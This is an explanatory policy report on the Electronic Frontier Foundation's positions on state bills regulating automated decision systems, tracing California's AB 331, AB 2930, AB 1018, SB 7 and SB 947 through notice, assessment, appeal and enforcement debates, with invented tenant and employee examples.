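# Hayley Tsukayama and the Electronic Frontier Foundation on State Bills about Automated Decisions and Algorithmic Discrimination

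## Who Hayley Tsukayama and EFF are, and what they ask of laws on automated decisions

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) is a San Francisco nonprofit that works on digital rights, mainly privacy, free expression and surveillance. Its staff bring lawsuits, build software and lobby legislatures. EFF's *Hayley Tsukayama* profile lists her as Director of State Affairs. She works with the legislative team on EFF's positions and public messaging about state bills, and with lawmakers, community groups and other advocates on EFF's highest-priority bills. Before that, she reported on consumer technology for The Washington Post for nearly eight years. The profile lists health privacy, surveillance, right-to-repair and consumer data privacy among her subjects, but not automated decisions. Those are one of many topics her team covers, and EFF monitored nearly 100 bills in California's 2024 session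 (EFF, 2024).

Since 2023, legislators in several states have proposed laws on software that helps decide who gets a job, a home, a loan or a public benefit. California has debated three general bills (AB 331, AB 2930 and AB 1018) and two about workplaces (SB 7 and SB 947). Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947 in September 2026, according to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026). Colorado enacted a broad AI Act in 2024. Tsukayama helps shape what EFF publishes about such bills, but an article in the organisation's name is EFF's statement, not hers.

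### The terms

An *automated decision system* is software that produces a score, classification or recommendation used to assist or replace a human decision about a person. Early California bills use the term "automated decision tool", and EFF often writes "automated decision-making". Most of the bills cover only *consequential decisions*, which materially affect a person's access to things like work, housing, credit, education or health care. The *developer* builds the system and the *deployer* uses it on people. For example, a company that sells tenant scores is a developer, and a landlord who buys them is a deployer.

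Bills differ in how much the software must contribute to a decision before the law applies. AB 331 covered tools that make a decision or are a "controlling factor" in it, but did not define that phrase. In its official analysis, *AB 331* (2023), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took the phrase to mean that a significantly different output would have changed the decision. In the same bill, *algorithmic discrimination* means that a tool contributes to unjustified differential treatment or impacts that disfavour people because of race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait. An *impact assessment* is a documented review of a system's purpose, data, likely harms and safeguards.

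A *private right of action* lets an affected person sue under the law, while *public enforcement* leaves enforcement to officials such as an attorney general or a civil rights agency. *Preemption* means that a higher level of government blocks the laws of a lower one. An organisation's *registered position* is its support for or opposition to a bill, as listed in the legislature's official bill analysis.

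### What went wrong in Michigan

The committee's main example of the problem was the error-prone, privately built system that Michigan used for unemployment insurance between 2013 and 2015, with minimal employee oversight. Citing a 2020 Time article, the committee reported that the system wrongly accused 40,000 people of fraud. Many of them had to pay heavy fines, declared bankruptcy or lost their homes to foreclosure. Less than 8% of the charges held up on appeal.

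The committee's wording doesn't make clear whether that 8% refers to all 40,000 accusations or only to those that people contested, and people with a good defence are presumably more likely to contest. Even if it refers only to contested accusations, more than nine in ten of those were not upheld. The committee also cited a breast-cancer screening system that matched radiologists as a second reader in a test on more than 275,000 cases, and it did not conclude that automation is bad in itself.

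The committee described the Michigan case as one of error and did not mention race or sex. A test for unequal treatment of groups might have found nothing wrong, but an explanation and a quick appeal to a person would have helped almost everyone affected. The bills try to address both error and unequal treatment, which require different tools.

### A tenant and her screening score

Suppose a woman applies for an apartment. The landlord buys a screening score from a software company and refuses everyone below 600. She scores 560. She doesn't know that the company has matched her to a stranger's eviction record, or that its formula relies on credit history in a way that gives applicants of her ethnic group lower scores than their conduct as tenants warrants. This case is invented, but *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy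 group separate from EFF, notes that landlords do use credit scores to choose tenants.

Advance notice comes first in time. AB 331 would have required the landlord to tell her, by the time she was scored, that a tool was in use, what it was for, how people and software shared the work, and whom to contact. She could then check her records before applying, or look elsewhere. She would not learn her score, though, and looking elsewhere would not help if every landlord in town bought the same one.

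Colorado's 2024 Act, as EFF summarised it in a November 2025 article, required deployers to give the reasons for a decision, the degree to which the system contributed, and the types and sources of its inputs. (Colorado has since revised that law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Colorado Revises Its AI Act*.) An explanation given after a refusal can tell a rejected applicant that an eviction record counted against her, but not how the formula treats other people like her.

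With a right of correction, she gets the stranger's record removed and her score rises to 590, but she is still refused. Correction changes only the data that go into the formula, not the formula itself.

An appeal with human review gives her file to someone who can consider more than the number, but its value depends on that person. EFF (2024) warned in its review of the year that decision makers tend to defer to these systems or use them as cover for their own biases. EFF's article in support of SB 7 described a partial remedy, under which a person must review other relevant information as well as the output before an employer disciplines or fires someone based primarily on such a system. Even a successful appeal corrects only one case, and the apartment may no longer be available by then.

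The impact assessment is the only item so far that could expose the biased formula, because it compares groups. AB 331 would have required an analysis of potential adverse impacts by race, sex, age, disability and other traits. The report would have gone to the state's Civil Rights Department, not to her. A landlord with fewer than 25 employees would have been exempt from writing one unless the tool affected more than 999 people a year, but the software company would have had no such exemption.

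Finally, a right to sue would let her seek compensation, a court order and attorney's fees from the landlord or the developer. It would not get her the apartment back, and she would have to prove a violation. That would be easy for a missing notice but hard for discrimination by a formula she has never seen, so her lawsuit would depend heavily on what the explanation and the assessment had revealed.

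The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act already provides some of this protection. It covers many tenant screening reports, and it gives people the right to be told when a report leads to a refusal and to dispute errors. It doesn't require anyone to test the formula for bias.

### Why EFF starts with transparency

On its current position page, *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026), EFF writes that limiting harm "begins, but doesn't end, with" meaningful transparency, due process and impact assessments. In a nearly identical passage elsewhere on its site, EFF names only transparency and concedes that algorithmic decision systems "can be useful". In both passages, EFF holds government to a higher standard, requiring systems that support consequential decisions to be interpretable, explainable and auditable. Many popular AI architectures do not meet this standard. In 2024, EFF wanted a complete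 ban on some government uses, such as predictive policing.

EFF values transparency duties largely as a baseline that "facilitates enforcement of other protections", as it wrote in its Colorado article. A rejected applicant who doesn't know that software scored her has no reason to suspect the software. EFF's 2024 review added that automation can help a company that breaks civil rights law avoid being caught. Consumer Reports (2025), an allied group, also argued that secrecy hinders the enforcement of existing consumer, civil rights and labour laws. EFF was worried about that enforcement before the state bills. It wrote *Algorithms Can’t Excuse Discrimination* in response to rules the federal housing department was considering, which would have shielded landlords, banks and insurers that use algorithmic models from lawsuits over unjustified discriminatory effects.

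EFF's 2024 article relied on a Consumer Reports survey of 2,022 US adults for evidence that people want these rights. About two-thirds were uncomfortable with landlords using such programs to screen tenants or banks using them to judge loan applications. In the survey, 83% would want to know what information went into a decision about them, and 91% would want a way to correct that information. This is good evidence of demand, but it doesn't show whether people who receive a notice end up better off, which a legislator weighing the cost of notices would want to know.

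EFF's call for explanations is also in some tension with its view of the technology. If machine-learning systems typically can't explain their reasoning, as EFF wrote in its 2024 review, then a duty to give reasons will often produce little more than a list of inputs. EFF accepts that government agencies therefore should not use such systems for consequential decisions. It asks less of private companies: access to the data, correction, an appeal, and protection from discrimination.

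After Governor Newsom issued an executive order on AI oversight in September 2026, Tsukayama and three EFF colleagues responded with a statement. *EFF Statement on California Governor's Executive Order on AI* (Alajaji, Noble and colleagues, 2026) welcomed the order as a way to start a needed conversation. It said the most immediate concerns were harms already happening through biased algorithmic decisions, naming employment first, rather than "sci-fi scenarios concerning rogue super-intelligence." EFF had taken the same position in 2024, when it opposed SB 1047, a California bill about catastrophic risks from AI models. Someone could agree with this ranking of dangers and still disagree with EFF about what a law should contain. Tsukayama also doesn't always discuss these decisions first. When asked in Tech Policy Press' *How US States Are Shaping AI Policy* (2025) what states were managing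 to pass, she began with deepfakes and deceptive media.

### What an assessment can find

EFF argues for impact assessments because notice, correction and appeal all depend on an individual coming forward. The Colorado article argued that an assessment puts a "proactive duty" on developers and deployers to find and solve problems before anyone complains.

Assessors can miss discrimination if they measure the wrong thing. In supporting AB 331, the NAACP's California-Hawaii conference cited a hospital algorithm that used past health spending as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients face more poverty and spend less on care, so the algorithm wrongly rated them healthier than equally sick white patients. An assessor who checked only whether the scores predicted spending could have approved the system. An assessor who compared how sick patients of different races were at the same score would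 have found the fault.

The deployer may also lack the knowledge to do this well. Business opponents of AB 331 raised this objection about technology that deployers buy from others, and the committee answered that developers already had to hand over documentation about the tool's limits, training data and testing. Companies would also be assessing themselves, which is a harder problem. EFF complained that SB 1047 rested on "a shaky self-certification mechanism", and a landlord's or vendor's report on its own product seems open to much the same complaint. In its Colorado article, EFF looked to the courts rather than asking for an outside auditor.

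### Why EFF wants people to be able to sue

EFF supports a private right of action because no agency will ever have enough resources to investigate every violation, and because industries often "capture" the agencies that regulate them. In the Colorado article, it applied both reasons to automated decisions but took its evidence from privacy law. EFF wrote that people in Illinois and Texas have similar legal rights over biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans, but that people in Illinois enjoy those rights far more in practice because they can sue.

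The comparison is some evidence for EFF's position, but weaker evidence than EFF treats it as. In a 2022 article on privacy law, EFF called the Illinois statute "by far the strongest" of the biometric laws, and pointed to its opt-in consent rule as well as its private right of action. If the two statutes differ in more than who can enforce them, lawsuits don't explain the whole gap in results. Biometric cases are also simpler, because the question is whether a company got consent before scanning a face, whereas the tenant with the biased score needs data about thousands of strangers to prove discrimination. The Illinois experience is therefore a better argument for suits over missing notices than for suits over discrimination.

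The business coalition against AB 331, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, said it was unclear whether courts would count a single deficiency in an assessment as one violation or as one for each person affected. The committee found this concern reasonable enough to suggest that the bill's author define "violation." Clearer drafting would resolve that objection, but not EFF's concern about thinly stretched agencies.

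### Why EFF opposes preemption

EFF made the same argument about privacy law. In a 2022 article, it opposed a federal privacy bill that would have overridden many state statutes. EFF argued that federal law should set minimum protections and let states keep or pass stronger ones, as it does for medical privacy. States also copy one another's laws. After Illinois passed its biometric law in 2008, Texas, Washington and New York City passed their own. Congress, meanwhile, acts slowly. By EFF's count, the last comparable chance for a federal privacy law had come eleven years earlier, when several of the products a new law would have to cover did not yet exist.

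In May 2025, when a House committee advanced a ten-year block on state AI regulation, EFF applied its earlier arguments to the proposal, writing that "many of the same arguments apply here". The block would have overridden existing laws, stopped states from responding to new harms and frozen the rules for a decade in a fast-moving industry. The Senate voted to remove it on 1 July 2025. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls the vote a clear rejection of the moratorium. When a draft presidential order against state AI laws leaked later that year, EFF also argued that automated decision systems had already produced discriminatory outcomes in housing, health care, policing and employment, and that the state laws, though imperfect, were "genuine attempts" to address the problem.

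EFF's argument mostly carries over from privacy to AI, since its claims about speed and experiment don't depend on the subject. But EFF broadly wanted more of the state privacy laws it was defending, whereas it said in May 2025 that it supports some state AI bills and opposes others, because many struggle to balance innovation and speech against consumer protection and equal opportunity. So EFF is defending the states' power to pass AI laws, including some it would oppose. It applies the same principle to local government. It liked that SB 7 would let cities and counties add their own protections, which AB 331 would have stopped them from doing on impact assessments.

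## California's general bills: AB 331, AB 2930 and AB 1018

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote all three of California's general bills on automated decisions. In their main versions, the bills applied to companies and government agencies and covered housing, jobs, credit, health care and several other areas. They drew on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the White House published in October 2022. The Assembly passed AB 2930 by 50 votes to 14 and AB 1018 by 50 to 16, but there is no record of the Senate passing either.

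EFF registered opposition to AB 2930. It has no known position on AB 331 or AB 1018.

| Version | Testing | Who could enforce |
|---|---|---|
| AB 331, 11 April 2023 | Yearly impact assessments, filed with the Civil Rights Department | The department, by fines; individuals, from 2026 |
| AB 331, 19 April 2023 | The same | The department, by fines; public attorneys; individuals, for discrimination only |
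| AB 2930, 15 February 2024 | Yearly impact assessments, handed over on request | The department, by fines; the Attorney General and local prosecutors |
| AB 2930, 28 August 2024 | Yearly impact assessments, employment only | The department |
| AB 1018, 10 April 2025 | Yearly evaluations by developers, plus outside audits | The Attorney General, local prosecutors, the department and the Labor Commissioner |
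| AB 1018, 28 August 2026 | No impact assessments | The Attorney General, apparently alone |

### AB 331: a right to sue that shrank in eight days

AB 331's $10,000 fine applied only to failing to send the Civil Rights Department an assessment within 60 days of completing it. Each day of using the system without filing counted as a new violation, so a company that kept using it for a month past the deadline could have owed about $300,000.

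The version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed on 11 April 2023 also allowed individuals to sue over any violation. They had to give 45 days' notice before seeking a court order. A company that fixed the problem in that time would avoid the order, but could still face a claim for damages.

By 19 April, an amendment had made the right to sue much narrower. According to *AB 331*, a page in the bill tracker of the California news organisation CalMatters, the new version let individuals sue only over algorithmic discrimination and left all other violations to public attorneys. The rejected tenant in the earlier example could still have sued over discrimination, but not over a missing notice, which would have been the easier case. The Assembly Appropriations Committee then held the bill, and it formally failed on 1 February 2024.

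The April 2023 committee analysis of AB 331 lists EFF as neither a supporter nor an opponent. The list includes only positions the committee received before its hearing, so EFF may have submitted one later. AB 331 was the only one of the three bills with a private right of action, which EFF considers essential, but there is no evidence that EFF supported it.

### AB 2930: the bill EFF opposed

In February 2024, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 2930, which did not allow private lawsuits. Companies would no longer have to file their assessments, but they would have to provide them within seven days if the Civil Rights Department asked. Prosecutors could seek $25,000 per violation for discrimination, but the department could not share assessments with them. In *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), the Assembly privacy committee said it was unclear how prosecutors were supposed to prove their claims. In April,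 Bauer-Kahan amended the bill to let the department share the assessments and bring lawsuits itself.

The same analysis lists EFF as an opponent and quotes its reasons. EFF objected that the bill applied "a one-size-fits all solution" to both private and government entities and to several kinds of decisions. It accepted that there may be common principles for evaluating these systems, but said that applying them "depends heavily on context". The committee attributed the statement to EFF and did not mention Tsukayama.

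EFF had a point, because a useful test of a parole algorithm looks quite different from a useful test of a tenant score, and EFF's own policy holds government to a higher standard than business. But AB 2930 left much of the context to the companies. It required them to analyse adverse impacts, describe their safeguards and explain how people would use the system, without prescribing one statistical test for every industry. The committee wrote that the bill prescribed only one policy outcome, a ban on algorithmic discrimination. EFF's objection would have been stronger if the quoted passage had named a duty that made sense for lenders, say, but not for hospitals.

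It doesn't mention enforcement either, so we can't tell from it whether EFF would have supported AB 2930 with private suits restored. AB 2930 was not among the six California bills that EFF said it was watching closely in a mid-2024 post, and EFF's review of the 2024 session doesn't mention it. In the mid-2024 post, EFF did support SB 892, which would have set safety, privacy and nondiscrimination standards for AI services bought by the state. Support for a bill confined to government purchasing fits EFF's complaint about covering everyone at once, but it is only indirect evidence of what EFF wanted instead.

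### What EFF's allies asked for, and what they accepted

Fifteen worker, consumer and civil rights groups, not including EFF, instead offered to support the bill if Bauer-Kahan amended it. In their joint letter of 3 April, Consumer Reports' *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), they asked her to restore the private right of action and the duty to file assessments, and to require independent auditors.

The groups were especially worried that the phrase "controlling factor" would let developers and deployers say that the law didn't apply. A developer could put a disclaimer in its marketing, or a deployer could have an employee rubber-stamp the output. The groups cited research that found few companies publishing audits or notices under New York City's law on hiring software, which has a similarly narrow scope. Bauer-Kahan changed the phrase to "substantial factor", later defined as anything capable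 of altering the outcome.

By late June, the bill also gave people an explanation after a decision and a chance to correct their data. If an assessment found a reasonable risk of discrimination, the company could not use or sell the system until it had reduced that risk. Business got concessions too:

- The definition of algorithmic discrimination now required "unlawful" rather than "unjustified" treatment, a change Google had requested.
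- Assessments given to the state became exempt from public records requests.
- The exemption for small deployers rose from fewer than 25 employees to fewer than 55, with the same exception as before for widely used systems.
- A deployer could skip its own assessment before using a system if the developer had done one, and if the deployer used the system unmodified and as intended.

Legislators did not restore the provision allowing private suits. Even so, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024) reported in July that several of the groups, including Consumer Reports, had moved to full support. They evidently preferred a law enforced only by officials to no law.

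EFF and ACLU California Action were still on the opposition list in July. The committee gave neither group's reasons. Google, insurers and hospitals were also on the list, though not necessarily for the same reason as EFF. Many of the industry groups wanted exemptions for their own sectors.

The final version of AB 2930, dated 28 August 2024, covered only employment and left enforcement to the Civil Rights Department. Three days later, the bill was moved to the inactive file at Senator Thomas Umberg's request, according to CalMatters' *AB 2930*, and it died without a Senate floor vote. Limiting the bill to employment addressed much of EFF's April objection. It is unknown whether EFF dropped its opposition in those last three days.

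### AB 1018: from audits to an appeal

AB 1018 was the most demanding of the three bills when the Assembly privacy committee analysed it in *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). It required developers to evaluate their systems every year and hire an independent auditor to check their work. Deployers had to notify people before a decision and let them opt out of the system. After the decision, they had to send a second notice within five days and allow 30 days for a correction or appeal.

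AB 1018 also changed what companies had to report. AB 2930 would have required them to assess the risk of unlawful discrimination, which the committee described as close to asking for a legal opinion. AB 1018 instead called for facts about whether the system was meant to treat protected groups differently and whether it was likely to affect them differently. A court could later decide whether a difference was illegal.

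A deployer whose system affected about 6,000 or more people over three years would have needed its own audit. The audit would have examined what the system actually did, while a developer's evaluation predicts how it will perform. In the tenant example, a vendor might find only small differences between groups' average scores, but the landlord's cut-off of 600 could still exclude one group far more often than another. An audit of the landlord's decisions would show that difference.

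Bauer-Kahan gave up or weakened most of these provisions for the hearing on 15 July 2025. She agreed to remove the opt-out and the deployer audits, delay the developer audits until 2030, replace the personal notice before a decision with a general one, and reduce the number of local prosecutors who could enforce the law. In *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote that she was dropping the deployer audits "despite the benefits of having this layer of oversight."

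The amended text is dated 17 July. The business coalition still opposed the bill in an August letter, *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025), from the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber). The letter used nearly the same words as the coalition's April letter opposing the earlier version.

A later version renamed the developers' evaluations "impact assessments". By 28 August 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1018*, the bill had dropped these assessments and any mention of auditors, and no longer required anyone to test the system. Developers would only have had to give deployers instructions for using it. People who received an adverse decision would still have been entitled to a disclosure and an appeal.

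On 30 August 2026, the Senate ordered AB 1018 to third reading, the stage at which it takes a final vote. CalMatters records no later action and still marks the bill "In Progress", though it lists a formal end for the two earlier bills. Bills in the second year of California's two-year session generally had to pass by 31 August, so AB 1018 almost certainly died without that vote.

EFF is not listed as a supporter or opponent of AB 1018 in the April and July 2025 bill analyses. In its December review of the session, EFF (2025) discussed SB 7, a workplace bill it had supported, but did not discuss AB 1018. Consumer Reports and EPIC supported AB 1018, but their support is not evidence of EFF's view.

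### Who should enforce the law

Business groups want one public enforcer and no private lawsuits. CalChamber's *Automated Decision Making Tools* (2025) argues that this would make the law apply uniformly. The coalition told the Senate Judiciary Committee that private lawsuits would discourage innovation, because compliance is difficult while the law and the technology keep changing.

Consumer Reports and its allies replied, as EFF does, that officials lack the resources to bring all the cases needed. The best support came from the Assembly privacy committee, whose staff learned in 2024 that the Civil Rights Department lacked the people and money to hold the administrative hearings that AB 2930 relied on. The groups also pointed to California's privacy law, which produced only one enforcement action in its first four years. They blamed that record on a rule letting companies fix violations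 before facing a penalty, so the record is better evidence against such grace periods than for private suits. AB 2930 also had a grace period, of 45 days.

Uniformity is a reasonable goal that private suits don't rule out, since appeal courts settle conflicting readings of a law. The business groups' worry about penalties is more convincing. They complained that AB 1018, like AB 331, didn't define "violation", and committee staff again agreed that the bill might need clarifying. At AB 1018's maximum of $25,000 per violation, a landlord who failed to notify 1,000 applicants could owe $25,000 or $25 million, depending on whether a court counted one violation or 1,000.

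But that risk came from public enforcement. AB 331 let private plaintiffs recover compensation for actual harm plus legal fees, with no fixed sum per violation. A suit by many plaintiffs could still be expensive for a company, but someone whose only complaint was a missing notice might have little harm to claim for. A legislature worried about ruinous liability would do better to define "violation" and cap the penalties than to ban private suits.

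The loss of private suits also has a limited effect on discrimination claims, because AB 2930 and AB 1018 left existing civil rights laws in place. An applicant could still sue for discrimination under those laws, although one of them, the Unruh Civil Rights Act, covers only intentional discrimination. Only officials could enforce the bills' new duties, such as notice and assessment.

### Whether assessments should be secret

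The business groups also wanted assessments kept confidential so they would not become "fodder for litigation". A company that knows a plaintiff's lawyer will read its report has a reason to look less hard for problems. In 2023, committee staff answered that secrecy could make it harder for the public and other agencies to respond to these systems. The allied groups added that public records law already protected sensitive information.

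AB 1018 proposed a compromise in 2025. The Attorney General could demand the full documents, which were exempt from public records requests, while the public would see short summaries of the audits. That seems a fair way to protect candour, provided that the Attorney General asks for the documents. Under AB 331, filing was automatic, so it didn't depend on an official already suspecting something.

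Another business argument, made in CCIA's *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Tools* (2024), a letter by a technology trade association and other business groups, was that bias exists whether people or software make the decisions. The coalition against AB 1018 went further and said that software can be easier to trace and correct than human judgment. This may well be true, but it is also a good reason to require testing, because testing should cost less if bias in software is easier to find.

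The coalition warned that the few existing auditors could charge inflated prices once the law required everyone to hire them. The delay to 2030 was meant to give the auditing market time to grow. The staff partly agreed with the critics about appeals. An employer can't easily reverse a decision after giving the job to someone else, and a group of lenders said that mortgage appeals would require a kind of manual review that the industry had not regularly used for nearly three decades. But the staff saw no reason why notices and opt-outs would be unworkable everywhere.

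### Small firms, and EFF's argument against AB 412

In CalChamber's April letter, *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025), the coalition complained that the bill targeted businesses of all sizes and asked the Assembly committee to exempt those with 100 employees or fewer. The staff replied that a start-up with a handful of employees can build a system that many people use. They preferred to base the audit threshold on the number of people affected, which makes sense if the purpose is to prevent harm.

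In *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025), a group of small business owners argued that the companies making their AI tools would raise prices to cover the cost of compliance, even if small deployers were exempt. Those companies would probably pass on some of the cost, but the letter's opening doesn't estimate how much. The July amendments had also already removed or postponed the audits, which the coalition had described as a major expense.

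EFF makes a similar argument about small developers in opposing AB 412, another Bauer-Kahan bill, which would require AI developers to disclose their use of copyrighted works. It also argues that existing law is enough. In a letter for EFF, associate director of state affairs Alajaji (2026) called AB 412 "A Solution in Search of a Problem" and cited pending lawsuits as proof that copyright owners can already defend themselves. Google had similarly argued about AB 2930 that discrimination that is illegal without AI is already illegal with it.

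EFF can hold its view on copyright and still reject Google's on discrimination, but the two cases are similar in that a rejected tenant often doesn't know that software scored her, just as a novelist often doesn't know whether a developer trained a model on her book. The cases differ more clearly in how hard it is to notify the people affected. A landlord knows which screening service it pays for, whereas a developer may have to work out who owns millions of separate works. That would justify treating a simple notice differently from a copyright inventory. It is a weaker reason to treat impact assessments differently, since they also take real work, and EFF's quoted objection to AB 2930 was about context rather than the cost to small firms.

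## California's workplace bills: SB 7 and SB 947

EFF supported both of California's workplace bills, which State Senator Jerry McNerney wrote and the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored. Governor Newsom vetoed the first, SB 7, in October 2025. He signed the second, SB 947, in September 2026, after legislators had narrowed it and removed the right to sue that early drafts included.

### What SB 7 would have required

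In September 2025, EFF urged Newsom to sign SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", calling it a "common-sense bill". EFF complained that employers use algorithms to judge job candidates' body language, predict when employees are organising a union and decide whom to fire.

The bill covered employees and independent contractors in business and government. It applied to decisions about hiring, pay, hours, duties, promotion, discipline and dismissal, but for most of these the main duty was notice. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025), the text that went to Newsom, required an employer to tell affected workers in writing at least 30 days before it first used a system. The notice had to list the types of decision, the sources of data, who built the system and any factors known to affect its output disproportionately. If the system set a quota, the notice also had to explain what could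 happen to someone who missed it. An employer could notify job applicants just by saying in the job posting that it used such a system in hiring.

Stricter rules applied to discipline, dismissal and "deactivation" (cutting a gig worker off from an app). An employer could not rely solely on the system for these decisions. If it relied primarily on the system, a person also had to review any other relevant information, such as supervisors' evaluations. The worker would get a second notice with the decision, and could ask once a year for a copy of their own data from the last 12 months.

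EFF described this as "some due process", which is about right. The law firm Fisher Phillips pointed out that the reviewer didn't have to overturn a doubtful output. Legislators had also removed a right to appeal from earlier versions, and EFF didn't mention the removal in its post. The bill required the advance notice to describe a right to correct data, but no section created that right.

SB 7 also barred employers from using automated systems to break labour or civil rights law, infer a worker's race, disability or other protected status, or profile workers for exercising their legal rights. Customer ratings could not be a system's only or primary input. EFF described the ratings rule as applying to discipline and dismissal, but the bill applied it to every employment decision, including raises.

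EFF warned in the post that employment algorithms often discriminate by race and gender. SB 7 banned illegal discrimination but did not require impact assessments, so an employer could have followed every notice rule without checking whether its system was biased.

The Labor Commissioner, a state official who enforces employment law, would have enforced the bill, as could public prosecutors. The civil penalty would have been $500, and workers would have had no right to sue. EFF praised the ban on retaliation but did not mention in the post who would enforce the bill or whether it allowed private suits.

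### The veto and EFF's response

According to the California Legislature's *SB 7*, the Assembly passed the bill 45 to 17 and the Senate passed it 28 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on 13 October 2025. In his veto message, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), he agreed that unregulated use of these systems can harm workers. But he objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools" and said the restrictions were too broad. For example, he said the rule on customer ratings would remove a way to reward good employees. According to Mintz's *California Passes “No Robo Bosses” Act* (2025), a law firm's briefing, he also said forthcoming privacy agency rules "partially covered" some uses.

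Newsom's objection about ratings was reasonable, but a ban limited to discipline and dismissal, as EFF had described it, would have met it. His complaint about notices also had some basis, since software that only assigns shifts could have required one. But the bill already excluded tools such as spam filters and calculators, and a notice costs far less than an audit. Given EFF's priorities, losing the notices was a major setback.

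Opponents had lobbied for the veto. In a letter titled *Veto Request*, state senator Choi (2025) complained that the bill regulated low-risk uses and counted contractors as workers. CalChamber (2025) later thanked Newsom for hearing the coalition's concerns about the bill's "sweeping approach".

In her review for EFF, *Trends to Watch in the California Legislature*, Tsukayama (2025) instead wrote that the veto came "in response to concerns from companies including Uber and Lyft". Her explanation is plausible, because the ratings rule and the coverage of contractors would both have affected ride-hailing companies, but she gave no evidence for it and didn't address Newsom's stated reasons. EFF expected to keep working with the labour movement on AI in the workplace in 2026.

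### What legislators gave up in SB 947

Sen. Jerry McNerney's office presented SB 947 as a "reboot" of SB 7 that addressed Newsom's concerns. The new bill dropped the advance notices, but its early drafts were tougher than SB 7 in other ways. The version described in the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 947* (2026) let workers or their unions sue for damages, banned software that predicts workers' behaviour, and limited the use of personal data to set pay.

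Amendments removed those provisions. The 4 June version, examined in the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026), still let workers sue, but the 16 June version left enforcement to officials. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that later amendments replaced "worker" with "employee" and reduced the right to a copy of one's data to a right to a description of it.

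| | SB 7, as vetoed | SB 947, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Employees, contractors and, for a brief notice, job applicants | Employees |
| Notice before use | Yes | No |
| Human check, if the employer relies primarily on the system | Review of the output and any other relevant information | Corroboration, using the system's own data or other information |
| If the check fails | No stated consequence | The employer may not use the output |
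| Notice after discipline or dismissal | Yes | Yes |
| Appeal | No | No |
| Access to data | A copy of the last 12 months | A "meaningful, objective description" |
| Limit on customer ratings | Yes | No |
| Enforcement | Labor Commissioner or public prosecutors | The same, but the commissioner has no duty to act |

SB 947 takes effect on 1 July 2027. Like SB 7, it bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) says that no other US state has such a ban.

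SB 947's narrower scope leaves out some of the problems that supporters described. In one of the Assembly privacy committee's examples, delivery drivers lost bonuses because cameras in their vans wrongly penalised them when other cars cut them off. SB 7 would have required advance notice of a system that affected their pay. SB 947 would give them a notice and a human check only if the lost bonus counted as discipline, and it would not protect contractors at all.

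SB 947 also replaced an "or" in SB 7 with an "and", which may matter. SB 7 barred employers from using a system to "identify, profile, predict, or take adverse action against" workers for exercising their rights. The enacted text of SB 947, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars them from using one to "predict and take adverse action". An employer that only predicts who will join a union could argue that it hasn't broken the rule. EFF had named this kind of prediction among its reasons for supporting SB 7.

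SB 947 is stronger in two respects, though. An employer can't use an output that its reviewer fails to corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The bill also shifts part of the burden of proof to the employer, which must show either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

### An employee dismissed on a productivity score

Suppose a woman answers phones for an insurance company. Software scores employees on how many calls they take, and the company fires those who score below 70. She scores 58 because she spent two weeks training new colleagues, which the software counted as idle time.

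Under SB 7, she would have received a notice describing the software, its data and any quota before the company began using it, or within 30 days of being hired. If the notice had been specific enough, she might have asked her supervisor to record the training. Under SB 947, she may not learn about the score until she loses her job.

Neither bill would let the company dismiss her based on the score alone. SB 7 would have required a person to look at other relevant information, if there was any, and her supervisor could have explained the gap. But the company could still have dismissed her. SB 947 would stop the company from using the score if the reviewer learned about the training and concluded that the score was misleading.

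But the reviewer might not learn about it. SB 947 lets a reviewer corroborate the decision with the data that produced the score, and the call log would show two weeks with no calls. Earlier drafts required an "independent investigation", which would have been more likely to catch the mistake.

Either bill would require the company to notify her in writing when it dismissed her. SB 7 entitled her to a copy of her data, where she could have found the two weeks. SB 947 entitles her to a description. If the company told her only that it had used "call volume and idle time", she would have trouble spotting the error, but a description with dates might be enough.

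She would have no right of appeal under either bill, though she could complain to the Labor Commissioner. If the case went forward under SB 947, the shift in the burden of proof ought to help her. But the bill shifts the burden after proof that a system was used for "a disciplinary or deactivation decision", which leaves out termination. This looks like a drafting mistake, since the same sentence later mentions termination, but the company's lawyers could argue that the burden never shifted.

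The company might also say that the score was only one factor among several. Neither bill defines "primarily", so a court or the commissioner would have to decide how much reliance is enough.

### The employers' objections

As with AB 1018, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected that SB 947 covered businesses of all sizes. They also complained that it regulated even low-risk uses. The California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) repeated the low-risk complaint in September. By then the complaint was much weaker, because the duties to corroborate and give notice applied only to discipline and dismissal, which are hardly low-risk for the employee.

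The Chamber's coalition was more persuasive about the proposed ban on predicting behaviour. It said that banks use predictive software to look for fraud, including by their own staff. The union federation replied that Teramind's software, for example, could flag employees as likely thieves based on their debts or spending habits. Legislators could have banned judging employees by their private finances while still letting banks look for suspicious transactions, but they dropped the general ban on prediction instead.

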